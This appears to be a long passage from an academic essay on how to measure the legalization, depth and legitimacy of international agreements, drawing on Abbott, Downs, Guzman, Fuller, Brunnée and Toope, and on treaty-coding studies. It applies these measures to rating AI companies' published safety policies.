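Raustiala takes his measure of substance from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996). In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, they ideally define depth as the share of the possible joint benefits in a policy area that an agreement captures. Because nobody can observe the ideal agreement, they instead use how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They apply this definition to what the treaty says, regardless of what states later achieve.

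They were arguing with what they call the managerial school, scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement. This school attributes breaches mainly to ambiguous texts, weak administrations or changed circumstances, and so holds that help and openness work better than punishment.

Downs and colleagues reply with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cuts to rehearsals have done any harm. She counts wrong notes at concerts in her own district and in one that made no cuts, finds few in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and if they sign only those they can keep without effort, a high rate of compliance is weak evidence that they would keep a harder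 one.

The argument uses game theory to show that deeper agreements need heavier punishments. Suppose two countries each charge tariffs of 100 per cent. Both would gain if both cut them, but each would gain more by cheating while the other complies. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. The only deterrent is the threat to suspend cooperation after a violation. A cut of 5 per cent needs a threatened suspension of two periods, and even a threat to end cooperation for ever can't sustain a cut larger than 37.19 per cent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the argument relies on the general pattern rather than the exact numbers.

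Arms control treaties have differed in how much they required of their parties. The first agreement on limiting strategic arms, in 1972, froze American missile launchers at a time when the United States was building none. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was much more ambitious, and the parties cheated on it. It let them convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American conversions weighed closer to 36,000.

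The regulation of oil tankers suggests how enforcement can support a demanding rule. Until 1978, an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and discharges ran from three to more than thirty times the limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which were expensive and took up cargo space, yet compliance became almost perfect. Ports could check for the required certificate and detain a ship that lacked it, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. The new rule was also much easier to check, so the case doesn't show that punishment alone produced the compliance.

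Downs and colleagues also call the Montreal Protocol shallow, because most of the cuts in ozone-destroying emissions came before states ratified it. So a treaty that looked like a clear gain in precision may have required little at first. But companies may have cut emissions early because they expected the treaty, so the timing doesn't settle whether it was shallow. Downs and colleagues also admit that their argument fails if the temptation to cheat is rarer in practice than game theorists assume, and that nobody can directly observe how common it is.

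Compliance can also understate a commitment's effect. Suppose that one country promises to cut a pollutant by 50 per cent and cuts it by 30, while another promises 2 per cent and delivers it. The first country is in breach even though it has changed far more. In *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, Meyer (2014) thinks that much international law may work like this. He suggests that some governments join human rights treaties knowing that they or their successors will fall short, because they want the resulting pressure to change policy over time.

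### Four instruments

If legal form and depth are separate, real agreements should exist in every combination of the two, and at first sight they do.

| | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | Moscow Treaty on nuclear arms (2002) | World trade agreements of the Uruguay Round (1994) |
| **Non-binding** | Forest principles (1992) | Basel Accord on bank capital (1988) |

In the Moscow Treaty, the United States and Russia each undertook to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 strategic warheads deployed by the end of 2012. This was a deep cut, roughly two thirds of their 2002 arsenals. But the White House said in a fact sheet, quoted by Raustiala, that the treaty "codifies the deep reductions announced" by the two presidents, and it added almost nothing to those announcements. It did make it more awkward for either side to change its mind, although either could withdraw on three months'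 notice and the treaty was due to expire on the day the limit took effect. I think the critics are right to call the treaty shallow, but only because the announcements were credible.

The Basel Accord set a minimum capital standard for large international banks of 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets. The committee that wrote it says that its conclusions were "never intended to" have legal force. The accord's depth varied by country. Compliance meant large changes in Japan, where many banks had little capital, and much smaller ones in countries whose banks already met the standard. Raustiala warns that any single figure for an agreement's depth hides such differences, and that powerful states can usually shape the terms to suit themselves. The accord belongs in the non-binding row as a pledge between regulators, but the European Community soon wrote the ratio into binding law, so a bank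 in Frankfurt had a legal duty to meet it.

The depth of the other two is easier to judge. Downs and colleagues judge that the Uruguay Round required more of its members than earlier trade rules had, and note that governments strengthened enforcement at the same time. The round's patent rules again required much more of some countries than of others. Environmentalists at the time called the forest principles "hopelessly weak, even a step backward", and it is hard to find anything in them that would have required a government to change what it was doing.

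A text's legal form doesn't determine its depth, but the two may influence each other. Raustiala cites the political scientist Beth Simmons, who found that governments hesitate to bind themselves legally when they might be unable to comply. If this is generally true, binding texts will tend to contain promises that are easy to keep. Raustiala also cites the suggestion that states may accept closer monitoring under a non-binding text than under a treaty.

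### What would have happened anyway

Measuring depth across hundreds of agreements requires a simpler method than studying the history of each. The best-known measure for trade agreements comes from the Design of Trade Agreements database, or DESTA, which Andreas Dür, Leonardo Baccini and Manfred Elsig introduced in 2014. Its basic index runs from 0 to 7. An agreement gets one point if it removes nearly all tariffs, and one for substantial provisions in each of six other areas: services, investment, technical standards, public procurement, competition and intellectual property. A second version of the index uses a statistical model to combine several dozen provisions.

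Coders need only the text to score an agreement, which makes the index easy to reproduce but means it doesn't measure departure from past behaviour. Two countries that already have strong patent laws earn the point for intellectual property without changing a statute. Downs and colleagues had noticed that economists used "depth" as the index does, for how far an agreement reaches past the border into domestic policy, and they set that meaning aside. The two kinds of depth probably go together much of the time, but a high DESTA score is not evidence that any country had to do anything new.

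Measuring depth in their sense requires a baseline, an estimate of what the party would have done without the agreement. Downs and colleagues propose using either the situation at signing or a projection of the trend before it, and concede that both are crude. An invented case shows how much the choice matters. A country emitted 100 units of a pollutant in 1990. Its economy then collapsed, and its emissions had fallen to 65 when it signed a treaty promising to stay below 95. Economists expected emissions to recover to 80 with or without the treaty.

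- Against 1990, this is a cut of 5 per cent.
- Against the level at signing, it allows a rise of 46 per cent.
- Against the forecast, it allows emissions 19 per cent higher than anyone expects, so it requires nothing.

Russia was in roughly this position under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which measured cuts from 1990, before the Soviet economy collapsed. Parties know how much the baseline matters and bargain over it. Meyer recounts that in talks on acid rain the United States wanted a standard based on the best available technology, much of which it had already installed.

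Sometimes there is no sensible baseline for what a party would have done without the commitment. The START treaty of 1991 cut the warheads it covered by about 40 per cent, but the Soviet plans needed for comparison ended with the Soviet Union that December. A company's plans are less likely to be lost in this way, but they are usually secret, and the company has reason to describe whatever it already meant to do as a sacrifice.

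### Why parties turn down credibility

States often don't make their international promises as credible as they could, even though such promises are hard to enforce. Koremenos (2020), in *The Continent of International Law*, took a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations and found that about half have no provision for settling disputes. Among environmental agreements, fewer than a third have one.

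Guzman's explanation is that a state that breaks a treaty mostly loses reputation, and its partner gains nothing from that loss. By contrast, a builder who breaks a contract pays the customer damages, so the payment leaves the two together no worse off. Binding form, dispute settlement and monitoring all make breaches rarer, but they also increase the parties' combined loss from each breach. States weigh these two effects against each other when they negotiate.

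Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose that a breach harms the injured state by 3 units more than it benefits the violator. If the agreement is a pledge, the chance of a breach is 20 per cent and the violator loses 2 units of reputation. If it is a treaty, the chance falls to 10 per cent but the loss of reputation rises to 10 units. The expected joint loss is then:

- Pledge: 0.20 × (3 + 2) = 1.0
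- Treaty: 0.10 × (3 + 10) = 1.3

The parties do better with the pledge, even though they will break it twice as often as the treaty. If the harm from a breach is 10 units instead of 3, the joint loss is 2.4 under the pledge and 2.0 under the treaty, so the treaty is better. If the violator could pay its 10 units to the injured state, the payment would cancel out, and the treaty's joint loss with a harm of 3 would be only 0.3. States almost never agree to pay each other damages, and Guzman doesn't claim to know why.

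A missing court is weak evidence of bad faith, because agreements may lack such features for other reasons. Koremenos (2011) notes that some agreements don't need a dispute procedure, and that very precise wording may serve the same purpose. Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, point to evidence from private contracts that the threat of coercion may crowd out willing cooperation.

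Guzman accepts that an agreement is either a treaty or not, but he treats the binding form as one more way to raise the stakes. Raustiala compares this to writing a promise on special red paper that everyone understands to mean "really serious". He objects that states have plenty of other ways to adjust how committed they are, so Guzman's account leaves it unclear why they should care so much about the binding form.

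The account needs some adjustment for a promise with a single author. When two states negotiate a treaty, each takes into account how it will benefit from the other's compliance. A company that writes its own policy bears all the consequences of being caught breaking it, while people outside the company get most of the benefit of a credible promise. Unless customers, staff or regulators reward credibility, the company has even less reason than a state to invite an outside judge.

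### The reply, and a promise to carry on as before

Defenders of the three scales can explain leaving out depth in the same way they explain leaving out compliance. If a text scored higher simply for being demanding, nobody could use the scores to test the claim by Downs and colleagues that deep agreements need stronger institutions. That seems right to me, and it means that a rater can use the three scales alongside a separate measure of depth.

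The dispute over whether obligation has degrees is harder to settle. Abbott and colleagues rank a treaty duty to "endeavor" to do something low on their scale of obligation, whereas Klabbers would say that the state is fully bound, but only to try. Both would excuse a government that tried and failed. The yes-or-no view is clearer that a government that never tried has broken the law. Some practice also supports this view. In a dispute over Heathrow airport charges, arbitrators decided what a British promise of "best efforts" required, despite the loose wording.

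Suppose an AI company writes, "We will continue to run these five tests on every new model before we release it", and has run all five for years. If the company didn't mean to bind itself in law, this promise is low on obligation, high on precision and low on delegation, the same combination as the Helsinki Final Act. Raustiala would call it a pledge with shallow substance and no structure. A second company releases its models within days of testing and promises to wait ninety days in future. Its promise rates the same on all three scales but is much deeper. If both companies kept their promises for a year, the first would have shown very little about how it behaves when a promise is hard to keep.

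The first promise may not stay shallow. Raustiala accepts that an agreement that only requires what its parties already do can still prevent backsliding, and gives the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example. If the five tests take two days now but two months in a few years, and rivals have stopped running them, keeping the promise will require a real sacrifice, and the company will have the most reason to delete it.

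## The view that rules bind through practice and legitimacy

The two positions above disagree about whether obligation has degrees, but both treat a commitment as a finished document whose properties an expert can list. Neither explains why anyone would feel bound by it. Finnemore and Toope (2001), a political scientist and an international lawyer, make this objection in *Alternatives to "Legalization"*, their reply to the journal issue that introduced the three scales.

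Finnemore and Toope objected mainly to the article's account of obligation. Abbott and colleagues had said that a legal obligation brings the rules, procedures and arguments of international law into play. Finnemore and Toope call this circular because it identifies an obligation by its effects without explaining how it comes to have them. The only source of obligation they could find in the article was consent: states owe a duty because they chose to sign. But a signature is often not enough to determine what a government does.

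Finnemore and Toope think the missing element is legitimacy, which requires the people a rule addresses to accept it as rightful. People are more likely to accept a rule if it is public, clear and stable, if they helped to make it and understand why it is needed, and if they argue disputes about it by reasoning from past practice. Such a rule creates obligation in what Finnemore and Toope call a "felt sense" as well as on paper. They suspect that legitimacy comes first, and that it also explains why governments are willing to hand decisions to a court.

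### Influential law that scores badly

Finnemore and Toope list vague rules without courts that have a lot of influence, which is evidence against the idea that law gets its influence from precision and delegation. In 1969 the International Court of Justice held that neighbouring states should divide the North Sea continental shelf by "equitable delimitation", considering all the circumstances. This rule is very vague, but it has shaped later negotiations and rulings over the seabed. Many environmental agreements rely on shared information and voluntary compliance, with no body that can order a government to do anything. Customary law may have no agreed text for a coder to read.

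The seabed example is weaker than it looks, because a court announced the rule and courts and arbitrators kept applying it. The rule therefore resembles early European competition law, which Abbott and colleagues rated as highly legalized despite its vagueness.

In a better test, published in the original journal issue, Ellen Lutz and Kathryn Sikkink examined whether Latin American governments complied more with human rights law where it was more legalized. Of the three areas they studied, compliance was worst with the rules on torture, the most legalized, and best with those on democratic government, the least legalized. They thought that a "norm cascade", a rapid spread of new standards from one government to another, explained the pattern better than legalization did.

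Finnemore and Toope conclude that precision and delegation "play absolutely no role" in compliance with these norms. Comparing three areas can't establish that, because the areas differ in other ways that could affect compliance. Torture is easier to hide than a cancelled election, and governments may write the strictest rules for the abuses that are hardest to stop. The result is still a good reason not to assume that a high legalization score predicts compliance, though Abbott and colleagues never claimed that it does.

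### The demand for something measurable

Judith Goldstein, Miles Kahler, Robert Keohane and Anne-Marie Slaughter replied for the original group in *Response to Finnemore and Toope* (2001). They complained that Finnemore and Toope had offered no coherent alternative with the breadth they wanted. They also asked for a research programme that would fairly test the critics' many empirical claims.

Coders can check whether a treaty names a court much more easily than whether a government feels bound. If the only evidence that a government feels bound is that it complies, then saying that it complied because it felt bound explains nothing. That would repeat the circularity that Finnemore and Toope found in the definition of obligation.

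Finnemore and Toope also objected to combining three features that can work against each other. More precise trade rules, for example, can weaken a government's commitment, because the industries that would lose can foresee this and organise. But the table of eight combinations keeps the features separate, so a researcher can use it to look for such conflicts. The objection is stronger against adding the three scores into one total. The two sides disagree less on this than their tone suggests, since Finnemore and Toope themselves think the separate components are more useful than the combined concept.

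### Fuller's criteria and the interactional theory

Toope had already begun work on an alternative with another international lawyer, Jutta Brunnée. They first set it out in 2000 in *International Law and Constructivism*, and a decade later published a book applying it to climate change, torture and the use of force. They call the theory "interactional" because they think law grows out of dealings among the people and governments who live under it.

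Brunnée and Toope (2011) explain in *Interactional international law* that participants first need a shared understanding of what they are doing and why. They needn't share goals. Governments, businesses and campaigners want different things from the climate talks, but they all know the technical language and the main issues. The rules must also meet certain criteria of legality, and people must keep applying, interpreting and arguing about them in ways that meet the same criteria. Brunnée and Toope call this last element a practice of legality. Without it, a treaty may be in force but have no effect in practice.

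The criteria come from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. In a 1964 book, he told the story of King Rex, who tries to make law for his subjects and fails in eight ways. Harmon (2025), in *Declaring Law*, lists the eight matching requirements using the philosopher David Luban's short labels. The last column below suggests where someone rating a company's policy could look for evidence on each requirement.

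| Criterion | Requirement | Evidence for a company policy |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Laws take the form of general rules | The text |
| Publicity | The public can read them | Whether the company publishes the whole policy |
| Clarity | People can understand them | The text |
| Consistency | They don't contradict one another | The text and the company's other policies |
| Feasibility | People are able to comply | The text and technical knowledge |
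| Constancy | They don't change too rapidly | Successive versions |
| Prospectivity | They don't condemn conduct that was lawful at the time | The dates of versions and events |
| Congruence | Officials apply them as written | Conduct |

Fuller saw law as a relationship in which officials can expect citizens to observe the rules only if citizens can expect officials to do the same. Brunnée and Toope think this view suits international law, where states both make the rules and are subject to them. When the relationship works, obligation becomes an "internalized commitment" that doesn't depend on a penalty.

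A rule without legal form may therefore bind more strongly than a treaty. One of Brunnée and Toope's examples is the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which asks all countries to act on climate change but expects more of some than of others. Its legal status is unclear, but it has shaped the climate negotiations. But support alone isn't enough to make a rule binding. Many governments back the "responsibility to protect", the idea that other states should step in when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. Brunnée and Toope judge that it falls short of law, partly because the Security Council decides each case politically and its permanent members can veto action.

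Hart, whose primary and secondary rules Abbott and colleagues adopted, thought Fuller had merely listed rules of efficiency. He said one could draw up a similar list for poisoning, and nobody would call it a morality. This objection barely weakens Fuller's list as a rating tool, because people still find it easier to follow rules that meet its criteria. But it is a useful warning that a policy could meet all eight and permit something terrible.

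The lawyer Martti Koskenniemi attacked the appeal to legitimacy. In a passage quoted in *The blinkered discipline?* (Roth-Isigkeit, 2017), he says that such talk avoids substance and serves to "ensure a warm feeling in the audience". This is a danger with company policies, because a company that consults widely and writes earnestly about safety could seem legitimate to many readers without limiting itself. Fuller's criteria offer some protection, since a rater can check them one by one.

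### The Helsinki Final Act

The Helsinki Commission's *The Helsinki Process* (2016) calls the Helsinki Final Act a "politically binding accord". The Act sits near the bottom of Abbott and colleagues' table, but many people credit it with great influence. The Soviet Union hoped the accord would confirm Europe's post-war borders, and Western governments got promises on human rights. Many in the West thought this was a bad bargain. CEPA, a think tank, recalls that Ronald Reagan accused the United States of giving its "stamp of approval" to Soviet rule over captive nations, and that nobody could enforce the promises it got in return.

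In May 1976 Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded a group in Moscow to monitor whether the Soviet government was keeping those promises. Activists in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Czechoslovakia soon founded others. An American counterpart, Helsinki Watch, later became part of Human Rights Watch. Richmond's *Helsinki and Human Rights* (2014) quotes Jack Matlock, a former American ambassador to Moscow, who wrote that the commitments provided the basis first for opposition movements and then for changes in the Soviet government's behavior. The Atlantic Council's *Fifty years later, the Helsinki process stands as a turning point* goes further and credits the Final Act with contributing to the end of communist rule.

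The early record was much worse. According to *Helsinki Final Act signed*, an article on History.com, the Soviet authorities crushed the Moscow group and arrested many of its leaders, and by mid-1978 the Helsinki process had nearly stopped. Anyone judging the Final Act in 1979 could reasonably have called it a failure. Mikhail Gorbachev revived the process in the 1980s, but his reforms had causes besides the Final Act, including a weak economy. Much of the praise for the Act also comes from diplomats and dissidents looking back on their own work.

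The narrower claim that people used the text is easier to support. The Soviet Union ratified a binding United Nations treaty in 1973 that covers many of the same freedoms, yet the monitors named themselves after the declaration, a choice that legal form can't explain.

Even so, Helsinki fits Finnemore and Toope's argument imperfectly. Soviet leaders in the 1970s showed little sign of feeling bound, and the pressure came from their own citizens and from foreign governments. The later theory in Brunnée and Toope's *International Law and the Practice of Legality* (2018) can accommodate this, because it holds that a rule can survive violations if enough other participants work to uphold it, although widespread failure to do so will eventually erode it. But Brunnée and Toope don't specify how much failure is too much, so both the arrests and the reforms seem to fit the theory, which makes Helsinki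 a weak test of it.

### A company policy that keeps changing

Constancy and congruence are the two criteria that a company's safety policy is most likely to fail. According to *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008), Fuller's concern about constancy was that a ruler might change the rules so often that "the subject cannot orient his action by them". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) finds the same worry much earlier in John Locke, who contrasted standing laws with the decrees of a ruler who makes them up as he goes along.

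Anthropic's policy went through nine versions in under three years, but a rater can learn little from that number alone. Brunnée and Toope accept orderly change. A new version that clears up an ambiguity upsets nobody's plans, whereas dropping the commitment to pause could. A rater would want to know which promises changed, how much notice the company gave, and whether it made the change just as an old promise was about to become hard to keep.

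It also matters whose plans the change upsets. Fuller was thinking of citizens who must obey rules made by others. Employees are in roughly that position, and they need to know which version governs a test due next month. Outsiders don't have to obey the policy but may rely on it, as when a legislator decides that a new law can wait. The changes never surprise the company, because it makes them. Fuller might not have counted such a policy as law. Harmon quotes the legal scholar Kenneth Winston on Fuller's distinction between legislation, which leaves people free to pursue their own ends within limits, and "managerial direction", which tells them how to achieve a superior's objectives. Much of a safety policy is managerial direction, so Fuller's criteria suit it best where outsiders rely on the text.

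For Brunnée and Toope, congruence includes compliance with a rule, but also how people interpret the rule, argue about it and enforce it. When Anthropic finished its tests three days late, it recorded and explained the breach, which is how one treats a rule that still counts. It then relaxed the deadline, perhaps sensibly. But a company can always improve its congruence by amending the policy to fit its conduct, and a rater who checks only the current version will miss this.

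Suppose that a company makes ten promises in January and rewords four of them during the year. In December its conduct matches nine of the ten as they now read, but only six as they read in January, so its congruence is 90 per cent by the current wording and 60 per cent by the original. The difference comes from three promises that it kept only in their new wording. The rewording looks like orderly change if the company announced it well in advance and gave reasons, but like an excuse if the company published it a week after acting against the old wording.

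### Evidence from outside the text

On this view, a year of a company's internal records would reveal more about its commitment than another close reading of its policy. Minutes of release decisions would show whether anyone mentioned the policy, whether its requirements were central to the discussion, and whether a project ever changed as a result. A rater could also survey employees anonymously, before any crisis, about what they expect to happen if a model crosses a danger threshold the week before its launch. If most of them expect a delay and give the policy as the reason, it binds them in a way that no codebook would detect. Its firm wording is weaker evidence of commitment if half of them have never read it. Surveying employees in advance also spares the rater from having to infer a sense of obligation from compliance.

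Such evidence could reverse the ranking of the two sentences about pausing. Engineers at one company may take "We may consider pausing development where appropriate" seriously and meet whenever a test result worries them. Another company may have written "We will pause development if X" and forgotten about it. A coder with only the two texts would rate the second company's commitment as stronger, but Brunnée and Toope would have reason to say that the first company has the stronger obligation.

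People outside a company usually can't see its internal records, just as the Moscow monitors couldn't see the Soviet government's minutes. But they can observe whether critics, rivals and regulators quote the policy against the company, and whether the company responds by citing a clause and defending its interpretation or just says that circumstances have changed. The internal records would be more informative, but the company decides who sees them and has a reason to release the flattering ones.

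## How researchers have turned the three dimensions into numbers

Published texts are easier to study than a company's internal records, and several researchers have written the detailed coding rules that Abbott and colleagues left out. These later studies are the best evidence on whether two readers would score a text the same way and whether the three dimensions remain distinct when measured.

### Yes-or-no questions about trade agreements

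Trade agreements often contain clauses on matters other than trade, such as child labour or air pollution. Lechner (2017), in *Non-trade issues in preferential trade agreements*, turned the three dimensions into a list of features that a coder can look for in those clauses. Each feature gets 1 if the agreement mentions it and 0 if it doesn't. The coder goes through the list separately for civil and political rights, economic and social rights, and the environment. The environmental list looks like this:

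| Dimension | Features | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Environmental protection as a precondition for trade; trade sanctions for violations; a general duty to respect the environment; a duty not to weaken protection through economic activity; a call for concrete measures or cooperation; a bare call for improvement or a mention in the preamble | 6 |
| Precision | Seven specific topics, such as air pollution, waste and wildlife; a general reference to the environment | 8 |
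| Delegation | Seven kinds of outsider who may monitor or advise; a joint monitoring body; who may file a dispute (2 items); who decides it (4); who enforces the decision (3) | 17 |

Suppose an agreement praises nature in its preamble and forbids its parties to lower environmental standards to attract factories. It has rules on air pollution and wildlife. A joint committee monitors them, and a member state can take a complaint to a panel that the parties set up for that one dispute. The agreement would score 2 for obligation, 2 for precision and 3 for delegation.

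Most of these questions are easy to answer, which is the scheme's main attraction. The precision items are the least convincing, because they mostly count the topics an agreement covers. A clause that sets a numerical limit on sulphur emissions would seem to earn the same point as one that promises to reduce air pollution. An agreement that covers all seven topics vaguely would outscore one that regulates a single topic exactly.

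### Adding the points or inferring their weights

Lechner offers two ways of combining the answers. The first is a simple sum, which weights every item equally, so dimensions with more items count for more. Delegation has 17 of the 31 environmental items and obligation only 6, although Abbott and colleagues thought obligation mattered most. An agreement earns three points for consulting businesses, unions and campaign groups, but only one for punishing violations with trade sanctions. One enforcement item records the absence of domestic legal enforcement, so adding up the whole list as written gives an agreement a point for a weakness.

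The second way is latent trait analysis, a statistical method that infers the weights from the data. It assumes that every agreement has some underlying degree of legalization that nobody can observe directly, and that more legalized agreements are more likely to contain each feature. In a common version, the probability that agreement *i* contains feature *j* is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)))

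Here θᵢ is the agreement's unobserved degree of legalization, bⱼ is the degree of legalization at which an agreement has a 50% chance of containing the feature, and aⱼ is how sharply that chance rises around bⱼ. Software searches for the values that make the observed pattern of ones and zeros most probable.

For example, two features might both have b = 1, but a = 2 for the first and a = 0.3 for the second. The chance of finding the first rises from 12 per cent in an agreement with θ = 0 to 88 per cent in one with θ = 2, while the chance of finding the second rises only from 43 to 57 per cent. Finding the first feature is therefore much more informative about the agreement, so the model gives it more weight.

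The choice of method can matter a lot. Suppose one agreement has a mention in the preamble (0.3), public consultation (0.4) and a general reference to the environment (0.5), where the numbers are invented weights. Another has trade sanctions (2.0), an independent tribunal (1.8) and a right for individuals to file disputes (1.6). Both have a simple sum of 3, but their weighted totals are 1.2 and 5.4. In the original version of the model, by the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, every feature has the same weight *a*, so the ranking is the same as under a simple sum.

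Inferred weights are less objective than they look. The model gives a feature a high weight if it tends to appear alongside the others, whether or not it is legally important. Negotiators copy clauses from earlier treaties, so a sentence with little legal effect may always appear with a tribunal clause, and it will then get a high weight. A powerful clause that usually appears alone will get a low one.

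The weights also depend on which agreements are in the sample. Lechner's original data covered 474 agreements, and Lechner (2018), in *The European Union's inclusion of Non-Trade Issues in Preferential Trade Agreements*, extended them to 665. Re-estimating the weights on the larger set could change an old agreement's score without any change to its text. The method would work badly on few documents. Twelve company policies rated on 31 items would give only 372 answers, from which the method would have to estimate 62 item values and a score for each policy.

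### How well different codings agree

To check the data, Lechner turned the coding scheme into search patterns and had a computer code the agreements again. One pattern finds passages that contain "respect", "human" and "right" in that order. It matches "The parties shall respect human rights", but it would also match "No party need respect human rights under this agreement". The average kappa between the manual and computer codings was 0.60.

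Lechner also compared the data with codings that other researchers had made of similar features:

| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Lechner's own computer coding | 0.60 |
| Spilker and Böhmelt, three-level measures | 0.52 |
| Kohl and colleagues, three-level measures | 0.49 |
| Morin and colleagues, 18 environmental features | 0.66 |
| Raess and Sari, 13 labour features | 0.75 |

The mean of the five figures is 0.60, which Lechner describes as "substantive agreement". UCSB Library's *Intro to Intercoder Reliability* (2025), a short guide for researchers, puts 0.60 at the top of the range it labels "fair". If two coders each call 20 clauses in 100 firm, as in the earlier invented example, a kappa of 0.60 means that they agree on about 87 of the 100. But they agree on only about 14 of the 26 or so clauses that at least one of them calls firm.

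These kappas are good enough for studying averages across hundreds of treaties, provided the errors are random, but not for judging which of two similar documents is stronger. The final data are probably better than the kappas suggest, since Lechner corrected random mistakes after each comparison. But the highest kappas were for concrete features, such as a ban on forced labour or a minimum wage. The coding scheme reports no separate kappa for obligation, precision or delegation, so the figures don't show which of the three is hardest to measure.

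### Counting vague words

Researchers probably disagree most about precision. Abbott and colleagues called the European Union highly precise, while the political scientist Liesbet Hooghe and her colleagues described it as an organisation of "studied imprecision".

One response is to take human judgment out of the scoring. A dictionary-based measure of imprecision starts with seven words that scholars treat as signs of vagueness: "appropriate", "reasonable", "critical", "necessary", "essential", "substantial" and "adequate". These came from a review of 473 articles that cite the original work on legalization, and synonyms from a thesaurus brought the list to 54. A computer splits a treaty into sentences and calculates the share that contain at least one listed word. A sentence with three such words counts only once, because the measure is based on the view of some linguists that a single vague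 word makes the whole sentence vague.

They applied the measure to the founding treaties of 76 international organisations, almost 20,000 sentences in total. On average, 9.3 per cent of a treaty's sentences were imprecise. The Bangkok Declaration, which founded the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), had none. The Helsinki Final Act, which the designers treat as the founding text of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), had the highest share, at 23.4 per cent.

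Abbott and colleagues' table lists the Helsinki Final Act as high on precision, so the two methods disagree about it. Governments argued over its wording for two and a half years, and qualifying words helped them reach agreement. One clause, for example, leaves unclear how long a state may take to examine a visa request. But a long text can contain many qualifiers and still make many exact commitments, and the measure doesn't show whether the qualifiers apply to the most important promises.

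ASEAN's perfect score is more troubling. The Bangkok Declaration is very short, and its drafters wanted an organisation with few formal procedures and no powerful secretariat. The measure's designers accept that ASEAN could be called fuzzy for those reasons, but they measure only the vagueness of the language. They also found that scores were only weakly related to a treaty's length, so the measure doesn't simply reward short texts. But a text that promises almost nothing can still score well, because its drafters have little to qualify.

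The running example has the same problem. "We may consider pausing development where appropriate" counts as imprecise because of the word "appropriate". Deleting "where appropriate" would make the sentence count as precise but no easier to break. By contrast, "We will pause within a reasonable time, and at most 30 days, if X" counts as imprecise despite its firm deadline. The measure also deliberately leaves out expressions such as "good faith", which would make too many sentences count as vague.

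Padding lowers the score too. If 10 of a policy's 50 sentences contain a listed word, it scores 20 per cent. Adding 50 routine sentences about meetings and job titles lowers that to 10 per cent without changing any commitment. A rater could avoid this by counting vague words only in sentences that contain commitments, but deciding which sentences those are would reintroduce human judgment.

The measure is still useful for comparing versions of one document. It gives the same result every time on the same text, and a sharp increase in "appropriate" and "necessary" in a new version would be worth investigating.

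### Asking whether a reader could spot a breach

A more direct approach is to ask readers how hard it would be to tell whether a party was complying. In *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, Koremenos and Hong (2012) describe how trained coders answered that question for a random sample of 234 agreements, which Koremenos also used to study dispute settlement. The coders graded each agreement on four levels.

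| Grade | Example of wording at that level |
|---|---|
| Very precise | Coffee exporters may not exceed the quotas in an appendix (1962 coffee agreement) |
| Somewhat precise | A ban on "any measures of a military nature", with an incomplete list of examples (Antarctic Treaty) |
| Somewhat vague | A right to express opinions "within the law" (African human rights charter) |
| Very vague | A right to "civil and political rights", which the text does not define (same charter) |

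An almost empty text would score poorly on this measure, because a reader would struggle to name anything that would breach it. The measure's weakness is that it gives a whole agreement a single grade. The African charter contains both somewhat vague and very vague articles, and two careful readers might disagree about which are typical.

Two coders read each agreement independently, and most coders had nine to twelve months of training. On 375 questions with simple answers, such as whether a treaty has a withdrawal clause, they disagreed about 4 per cent of the time. Unlike kappa, that figure is not corrected for chance agreement. Precision required more judgment, so a third coder reviewed every agreement for precision alone and changed 15 per cent of the grades, or about 35. All but one of those grades changed by a single level. This suggests that people can grade precision roughly but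 will often disagree about adjacent levels, even after months of practice.

Coders rated 98 per cent of economic agreements as somewhat or very precise, but only 61 per cent of human rights agreements. Koremenos and Hong suggest that some agreements need precision more than others, so vague terms don't necessarily show that governments are insincere about human rights. If two rival powers agree only to "reduce ballistic weapons", the one that cuts more could end up worse off than with no agreement, so both need exact numbers. If two countries agree to abolish child labour but one defines a child as under 18 and the other as under 15, both may still prefer the agreement to nothing. Once Koremenos and Hong accounted for this difference and for the number of parties, the gap in precision between human rights and security agreements shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

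The American Convention on Human Rights, for example, requires the law to protect the right to life "in general, from the moment of conception". Twelve of the 23 states in the regional organisation permitted abortion in some cases, and the words "in general" let all of them accept the text. A low grade for precision can therefore reflect an honest disagreement among the drafters, but a reader will still have trouble identifying a breach.

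### Measuring delegation and testing whether the scales are independent

Hooghe, Gary Marks and their colleagues measured the authority of the same 76 organisations for every year from 1950 (or the organisation's founding, if later) to 2010. Their *How We Apply the Coding Scheme* (2017) distinguishes two ways a state can give up control. Member states can delegate authority to an independent body, such as a secretariat or a court, or pool it by exercising it together, for instance through majority votes that bind the states that lose. Only delegation meets Abbott and colleagues' definition, which requires a third party.

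Their scheme has 34 items on who sits in each body and who decides what. Coders record, for example, which body sets the agenda, which takes the final decision on the budget or on new members, and which settles disputes. Hooghe, Marks and colleagues accept that there is "no escape from interpretation". They mark doubtful scores with symbols for thin information, cases that fall between two levels, disagreement among coders or experts, and contradictory sources. This seems more useful than one average kappa for the whole data set, because readers can see which scores to distrust.

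Delegation involves much more than courts. In 2010, 27 of the 76 organisations had no third-party dispute settlement, but many of those had secretariats with some authority of their own. Université Laval's *Other codings of IEA design features*, a catalogue of data on environmental agreements, includes a study by Jessica Green and Jeff Colgan of the functions that states delegated in 152 agreements. Of these functions, 55 per cent were implementation, 22 per cent were rule-making and only 6 per cent were adjudication, so a rater who looked only for courts would miss most of the delegation in this field.

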